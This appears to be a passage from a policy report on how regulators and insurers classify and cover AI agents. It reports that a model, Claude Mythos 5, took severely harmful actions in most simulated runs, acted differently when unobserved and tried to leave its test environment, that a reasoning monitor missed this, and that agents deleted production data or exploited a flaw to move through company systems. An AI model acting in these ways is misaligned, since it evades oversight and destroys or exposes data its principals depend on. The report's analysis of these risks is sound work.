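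Narayanan and Kapoor accept some special measures for AI. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with forecasters who expect much faster change, both sides agreed that transparency, auditing and incident reporting are useful and that AI should not yet control critical systems. They also agreed that an AI matching people at nearly everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Much of their remaining disagreement is about how soon such AI will arrive. If the forecasters are right, regulators will have little time to learn from early uses.

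### The case against it

One objection to treating agents as ordinary products is that they change after sale. The provider can replace the underlying model overnight, and customers can connect the agent to new tools, so an earlier assessment may no longer describe the system. Regulators have faced this problem with medical software and cars, but agents can take a much wider range of actions.

Many firms also depend on the same few models. Suppose 10,000 firms each give an agent 100 tasks a day, and an update makes it mishandle one task in 1,000. Each firm sees about one error every ten days and may dismiss it, but together the firms have 1,000 errors a day. Each sector regulator would see only some of these errors. Model testing has also become concentrated, and the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved tests by one company, Irregular.

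The objection with the most direct evidence is that tests may not predict how a model behaves in use. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were correct, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

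Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and a test of 3,000 runs would miss a failure that rare 88% of the time. This rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because it depended on the misconfiguration and on instructions to attack, but it shows how large a test would have to be to find failures this rare.

This evidence is also a reason not to rely on licensing, since a regulator that approved models based on tests would face the same difficulty. It better supports limiting what agents can access, monitoring them while they run, and requiring failures to be reported.

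Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, similarly argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. Businesses already limit what employees can do alone, and they could apply similar limits to agents without waiting for legislation.

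The threat of dismissal or prosecution may not deter a model as it does an employee, and a thousand copies of one model can make the same mistake together. A stop button helps only if someone is watching. The test runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic said monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Its newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour in the company's tests. But another type of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it judged from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

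### How agents could become routine

Most AI agents have never faced special scrutiny, and it is unclear whether they ever will. For agents built on the most advanced models, the earlier cases suggest several ways that scrutiny could fade. What follows is conjecture.

Organisations may acquire agents as features of software they already use. An update could add an agent to a hospital's records system or an office suite, with no new purchase to prompt a review. Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and a familiar product name could similarly hide a new function here. Signs of this would include suppliers switching agents on by default and contracts that give an agent new powers without mentioning them. After December 2027, another sign would be a gap between the number of employers who say in surveys that they use AI to screen applicants and the number of such systems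 in the EU's register of high-risk AI.

Makers with a good record may win exemptions, which Harrison.ai sought for its radiology software. An AI developer could argue that several safe releases, or a clean audit, should let its next model skip some tests. Signs of this would include legislation that approves developers instead of models or shortens reviews for established companies, and auditors who examine a company's procedures but not each new model. Anthropic's results are a reason for caution about relying on a developer's record. Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models it tested to attack outsiders or leave its test environment, so the record of Anthropic's other models would have been a poor guide to it.

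Regulators may also accept human approval that has become a formality. Suppose an agent sends an employee 300 approval requests a day, and the employee has 20 minutes to review them. That leaves four seconds for each request, which is too little time to check it, yet the firm could still report that a person had approved every action. Signs of this problem would include approval rates close to 100%, decisions made within seconds, buttons that approve all future requests, and rules that require a human signature without any measure of how many errors people catch. A firm could test its reviewers by occasionally inserting requests that they ought to refuse and counting how many they approve.

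Some products already replace part of this approval with software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode in which a separate program blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic found that this program would have stopped two of the three main incidents. An automatic check may well be better than a hurried person's approval, but regulators would need to know its error rate and would be wrong to count it as human oversight.

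## How insurers classify AI agents

Regulators mostly classify an AI agent by its job, but the exclusions that US insurers began filing in 2025 generally apply whenever AI contributed to a loss, whatever its job. Insurers have no agreed class for agents, so one of a company's policies may cover an agent's mistake without mentioning AI, another may exclude the same mistake, and a third may cover it explicitly.

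### The 2026 endorsements

In July 2025, ISO, whose standard wording most US general liability policies build on, published forms that exclude generative AI from coverage. From January 2026, insurers could choose whether to add three of these forms to their policies.

| Endorsement | Where it applies | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
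| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes claims such as defamation and invasion of privacy. Either of the first two endorsements would remove cover if a shop's chatbot libels a rival, but only CG 40 47 would remove it if the chatbot gives advice that injures a customer.

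ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based system that has learned from data and has the "ability to create content or responses". The definition depends on what the system can do, so an agent built on a language model should meet it even when the harm came from an action, such as deleting a file, and not from anything it wrote. It is less clear whether a program that only scores or sorts meets the definition.

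The endorsements exclude cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI, without specifying who must have used the AI, how much, or whether it made a mistake. Rosanes writes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a contractor who used AI for a single estimate on an otherwise conventional job could lose cover for a later claim on that job. In *What construction companies should know*, the insurance broker Gallagher gives the example of an AI-assisted drawing with an error that contributes to a structural failure. Gallagher says the insurer may argue that the exclusion applies even if the project's staff reviewed and approved the drawing. The FDA eased its policy on decision software partly because a clinician reviews the output, but under this wording human review might not help the customer keep cover.

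Courts may not read the exclusions that broadly. US courts generally read exclusions narrowly, as Merck's insurers found, and an insurer may still have to defend a lawsuit that mixes AI-related allegations with others, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*. As of July 2026, there was no leading case on the new exclusions, a lawyer told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

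### Exclusions that go further

Some insurers have written wider exclusions. W. R. Berkley's, which National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reprints, removes coverage for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. It lists a policyholder's failure to spot content that someone else made with AI, promises made by a chatbot, and statements to investors about AI. Berkley intended it for directors' and officers', fiduciary and professional liability policies. Professional liability policies cover claims that a firm's mistakes at work cost someone money.

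Berkley's definition of AI is close to the one in the EU's AI Act. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That would probably include mammogram software and spam filters as well as AI agents. The EU sorts the systems that meet its definition by risk, whereas Berkley's endorsement excludes every system that meets its own.

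AIG and Great American also asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which relays a Financial Times report. AIG told regulators in Illinois that claims related to generative AI would probably increase.

### Filings and actual use

Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, searched state filings and found 4,078 records of generative-AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, of which 2,369 were in force. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites the 2,369 figure and reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April. The article's title overstates the evidence, because the figure counts state-level filings. One insurer filing one form in 40 states could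 account for 40 records, and the count doesn't show how many customers have the exclusion.

Insurers may file a form to have approval before they need it, or because they plan to apply it only to risky customers, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* from Big "I", an association of independent insurance agents. Joe Lam, who helped write the endorsements at Verisk, ISO's parent company, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that Gallagher has seen the exclusions start to appear in general liability policies.

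Firms with a commercial interest have made stronger claims. The co-founder of Testudo, which offers separate AI cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risks, said that most companies had lost protection they assumed they had, often without notice. She also cautioned that insurers do not necessarily apply the exclusions they file. The filings therefore cannot show that most companies have lost protection.

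Insurers are most cautious about umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim has used up the ordinary policy. These policies accounted for about 40% of the generative-AI exclusions that the data firm Insuraviews examined in early 2026. Suppose a company has $1 million of ordinary liability cover and $10 million of excess cover, and only the excess policy excludes AI. If an AI-related injury leads to a $5 million judgment, the ordinary policy pays $1 million and the company pays the remaining $4 million.

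State regulators had approved over 41% of the filings in the Insuraviews data and rejected fewer than 1%. They rejected filings for overly broad wording, missing definitions, conflicts with state AI laws, and wording that freed the insurer from defending its customer in court. Kansas was stricter about year 2000 exclusions.

### An agent that had permission

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The most recent surviving copy was three months old. According to *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026), there was no attacker, and the agent had used an access token with too many permissions.

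In a similar hypothetical accident, a firm that manages patient records for dental clinics gives an agent access to one clinic's records to merge duplicates, and the agent deletes all the records. The clinic claims $300,000 from the firm for rebuilding the records and for lost business. The firm also spends $100,000 of its own on investigation and repairs.

The firm's general liability insurer will probably pay nothing, with or without an AI endorsement such as CG 40 47, because the standard policy has not treated electronic data as tangible property since 2001. The endorsement would matter if somebody were hurt. If a dentist gave a patient a drug and the missing record showed an allergy to it, the patient might sue the firm for bodily injury. ISO stopped applying its data exclusion to bodily injury in 2013, so without CG 40 47 the policy might cover that claim, unless it also excluded professional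 services. With CG 40 47, it would not.

The firm's professional liability policy fits the clinic's $300,000 claim much better, because the clinic can argue that the firm was careless to give the agent so much access. An exclusion like Berkley's would remove this cover. Even without one, this kind of policy covers claims by other people and would not normally pay the firm's own $100,000.

The remaining policy, cyber insurance, usually covers both kinds of cost after a security incident. Most cyber policies assume a specific security event, such as a server attack or an employee stealing data, according to the Reuters report *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026). In this case, nobody broke in, and the agent used credentials the firm had given it. Unless the policy also covers accidents, the insurer may owe nothing. A firm with a Berkley-style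 exclusion in its professional policy could then recover none of its $400,000 from its three policies.

Reuters describes a different failure. A company gives an agent access to its network to fix security flaws, but the agent exploits one, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. Suppose this happens at the same records firm.

| Policy | The agent deletes the clinic's records | The agent exposes patient data while fixing a flaw |
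|---|---|---|
| General liability | Probably no cover unless someone is hurt, and none for injury under CG 40 47 | Possible cover for a privacy claim, which CG 40 47, CG 40 48 or an older data-breach exclusion would remove |
| Professional liability | Covers the clinic's claim unless the policy excludes AI | Covers the clinic's claim unless the policy excludes AI |
| Cyber | Doubtful, because the agent had permission | Stronger, because the agent went beyond its task |

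The firm could argue that the agent's access became unauthorised when it exploited the flaw, much as an employee's access would. The insurer could reply that the agent was the firm's own tool, and that the policy's definition of an attacker was written with a person in mind. If the policy covers accidental disclosure of personal data, the firm does not need to win that argument.

This wording may lead cyber policies to reward careful firms, though the policies' drafters probably didn't intend that. A firm that gives its agent narrow permissions can show exactly when the agent exceeded them, while a firm that gives its agent access to everything has little basis for calling any action unauthorised.

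### A known risk made worse, or a new one

Cyber insurers have mostly kept AI in their ordinary policies. The global head of cyber at the insurer QBE told Reuters, "AI is treated as a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". On this view, AI may write a more convincing fraudulent email or find a weak server faster, but it causes a kind of loss that insurers already know. Some insurers have added endorsements that, according to Salangsang, specify that a security failure caused by AI is still a security failure, and that a payment made on a deepfake's instructions still counts as fraud.

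This reasoning works for criminals who use AI, but less well for an agent that makes a mistake. QBE says losses remain covered if AI leads to a conventional cyber incident, and the deletion at the records firm was not one. An endorsement confirming that AI-caused security failures count would not help either, because there was no security failure.

Kenneally takes the objection further, judging that no standard cyber precaution would have helped in 329 (92%) of the 357 publicly reported AI incidents she examined from about April 2025 to March 2026. Multi-factor authentication, for example, confirms who is logging in but not whether an authorised agent's decision is right. Her figure is a poor guide to how often cyber insurers will face such losses, because her incidents include biased decisions and harmful outputs that cyber policies were never meant to cover. It is better evidence that insurers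 will learn little about a customer's agents if they ask only about passwords and software updates.

Insurers also have reasonable grounds for excluding AI. Underwriters set general liability premiums to cover risks such as falls and faulty products, and never accounted for the losses AI might add. Lam argues that if underwriters could not exclude a risk, they might refuse the customer altogether.

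AI is difficult to separate from everything else a business does. Nick Studer of the insurance broker Marsh said it would be "impossible to unbundle it from the causal pathways" that lead to a loss (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). If a firm uses AI to draft its contracts, plan its deliveries and answer its customers, a broad exclusion could apply to almost any claim against it. Marsh makes money by arranging cover for businesses, so it has an interest in this argument, but the wording of the exclusions supports the argument.

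Which of these approaches an insurer takes depends largely on the type of policy. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's note, calls cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover for now and finds the widest exclusions in policies for directors, officers and employment claims. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) summarises research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurers moved from silence on AI to either express cover or absolute exclusions. A customer can therefore end up with a gap in cover that no single insurer intended.

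### Separate cover and its conditions

A few insurers and start-ups sell cover made for AI, but Kenneally says its limits tend to be low relative to the risk. Ordinary cyber policies that name AI may also cap the payment for AI claims. Salangsang gives the example of a company with $5 million of cyber cover that could collect only $500,000 for an AI claim.

| Seller | What it covers | Known conditions |
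|---|---|---|
| Testudo, selling through Lloyd's | Claims by others over AI errors, defamation, copyright, injury, damage and leaked data | No lengthy audits; no cover for firms that develop AI, sell it as a service or customise models for specific uses |
| Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL | Specific AI failures, such as underperformance, false outputs and copyright infringement | Terms vary |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI agents | Policies tied to its own standard, AIUC-1 |

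Testudo's cover might not suit the firm that manages dental records, based on the conditions described in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published before the launch. Testudo planned to insure financial loss from negligent acts and errors arising from AI "outputs", so the firm might have to argue that a deletion is an output. The firm might also fail to qualify if it had adapted the model itself.

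AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the international Financial Stability Board, says the AIUC standard has controls that restrict an agent to approved tools, limit how much it can spend or how often it can act, and record what it does. A firm can also require human approval for sensitive actions. Testers then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its task. AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a particular installation is safe, because the risk also depends on the agent's tools and permissions.

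Such limits help an insurer because they can bound a loss before there is any claims record. If an agent can issue refunds of up to $200, no more than 50 a day, and someone checks them each evening, a fault can cost at most $10,000 before a person has a chance to notice. The insurer can calculate that maximum without knowing how often agents fail. Even if 1,000 customers have the same limits and all their agents fail on the same day, the total loss is at most $10 million. For deletion, the equivalent protection is a backup that the agent's credentials can't access, which PocketOS lacked.

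A certificate can go out of date quickly. AIUC recommends reassessing an agent after changes to its model, instructions, tools, permissions or human supervision, among other things. Testing only the controls that a change affects would be cheaper, but someone has to notice the change, which the model's supplier may have made.

AIUC both certifies agents and sells insurance for them. This could make it a better judge than an auditor who only collects a fee, because lax certification would lead to claims. The arrangement could also tempt AIUC to certify too easily while business is growing and losses are still to come. The effect depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself rather than passing to other insurers.

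Testudo's promise not to burden customers with audits may attract more of them than AIUC's tests, just as cyber insurers won customers with short forms before ransomware attacks surged.

### What could bring agents into standard policies

John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, told analysts in October 2026 that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". More claims would give insurers a basis for pricing. As a rough guide, an insurer needs about 100 claims to estimate a claim rate to within 20%. If 1% of customers claim in a year, 10,000 customers would take a year to produce that many. By then, many of them would be running newer models.

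Insurers also need to know what happened in each incident. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary, describes an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory, and notes that it was difficult to reconstruct what the agent did and why. Such losses are hard to price because records are thin and agents' behaviour varies from run to run. AIUC recommends recording an agent's actions, the tools it used and the permissions it exercised, and treating the model's own account of its reasoning as unverified.

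Shared standards could help insurers compare customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by AIUC whose co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates on incident data, standards, pricing and monitoring. It cites Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, as a precedent. AIUC would gain from such a market, but the report also warns that agents' abilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability.

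Pressure from customers may bring AI agents into standard policies before data or standards do. A lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal expects some insurers to avoid broad exclusions, because these make policies less attractive, and to charge extra for AI risk instead. Public agencies could also push insurers this way. Gallagher warns that many agencies assume a contractor's standard policy covers injury and damage, so an AI exclusion could leave the contractor short of what its contract requires. If agencies start refusing such contractors, insurers would have a reason to drop the exclusion or sell the cover back.

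Insuraviews expects insurers to divide into those that exclude AI entirely and those that exclude it except for uses the customer has disclosed and can audit. That exception would resemble the Kansas rule on the year 2000 computer problem, which protected firms that had shown their systems were ready.

### One model, many customers

The main obstacle is that many companies rely on the same few models. An executive at the broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 linked claims caused by one AI provider's error, according to Salangsang. The difference is that linked claims could add up to much more. Policy limits cap what insurers owe for one company's loss, and several insurers usually share that amount. If 10,000 companies each have $1 million of cover, insurers could owe up to $10 billion for the same fault.

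Insurers may cover ordinary agent errors under standard policies but exclude failures shared by many customers, because a long run of ordinary claims would reveal little about the risk of such correlated losses. Verisk's Jenny Soubra told Reuters that some in the industry are discussing exclusions that would apply when one model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations. Such exclusions would leave customers without cover in the worst scenario. They would also lead to disputes like those over state-backed cyberattacks, because someone would have to prove that separate losses had a common cause. Two companies might use the same model with different instructions, tools and safeguards, and each company's insurer could have a reason to blame the model.

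If exclusions leave a gap in coverage, large companies can set up their own insurance subsidiaries, as Fenwick suggests, though they then pay for losses with their own money. For the most extreme failures, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes other arrangements, including a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers, bonds that pay out after a catastrophe, and government support.

### Evidence or competition

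As of December 2026, insurers that added AI agents to standard policies would be responding more to competition than to evidence about losses. Insurers have paid hacking and fraud claims for years, so they have reason to think they understand the AI-assisted versions. They have no comparable record of losses caused by agents using access their owners gave them. Beazley's spokesperson told Reuters that companies want AI risks included in broad cyber policies. That demand gives insurers a reason to sell the cover, but it isn't evidence of what the cover will cost them. Falling prices in the US cyber market also make it harder for an insurer to exclude risks that a rival will cover.

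The exclusions do not rest on claims data either. Insurers filed many of them before they had seen many losses, as a precaution against a risk they could not price. Much of the current cover reflects neither competition nor evidence. AIUC estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may sit in conventional policies not designed for them. AIUC sells cover itself, but its estimate is plausible because most of the exclusions appeared so recently.

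An insurer's terms should indicate its motive for covering AI agents. An insurer that charges more when an agent can delete its own backups, or asks which agents share a model, is trying to price the risk. One that adds agents to a policy at no extra cost and asks nothing about their permissions is probably trying to keep the customer.
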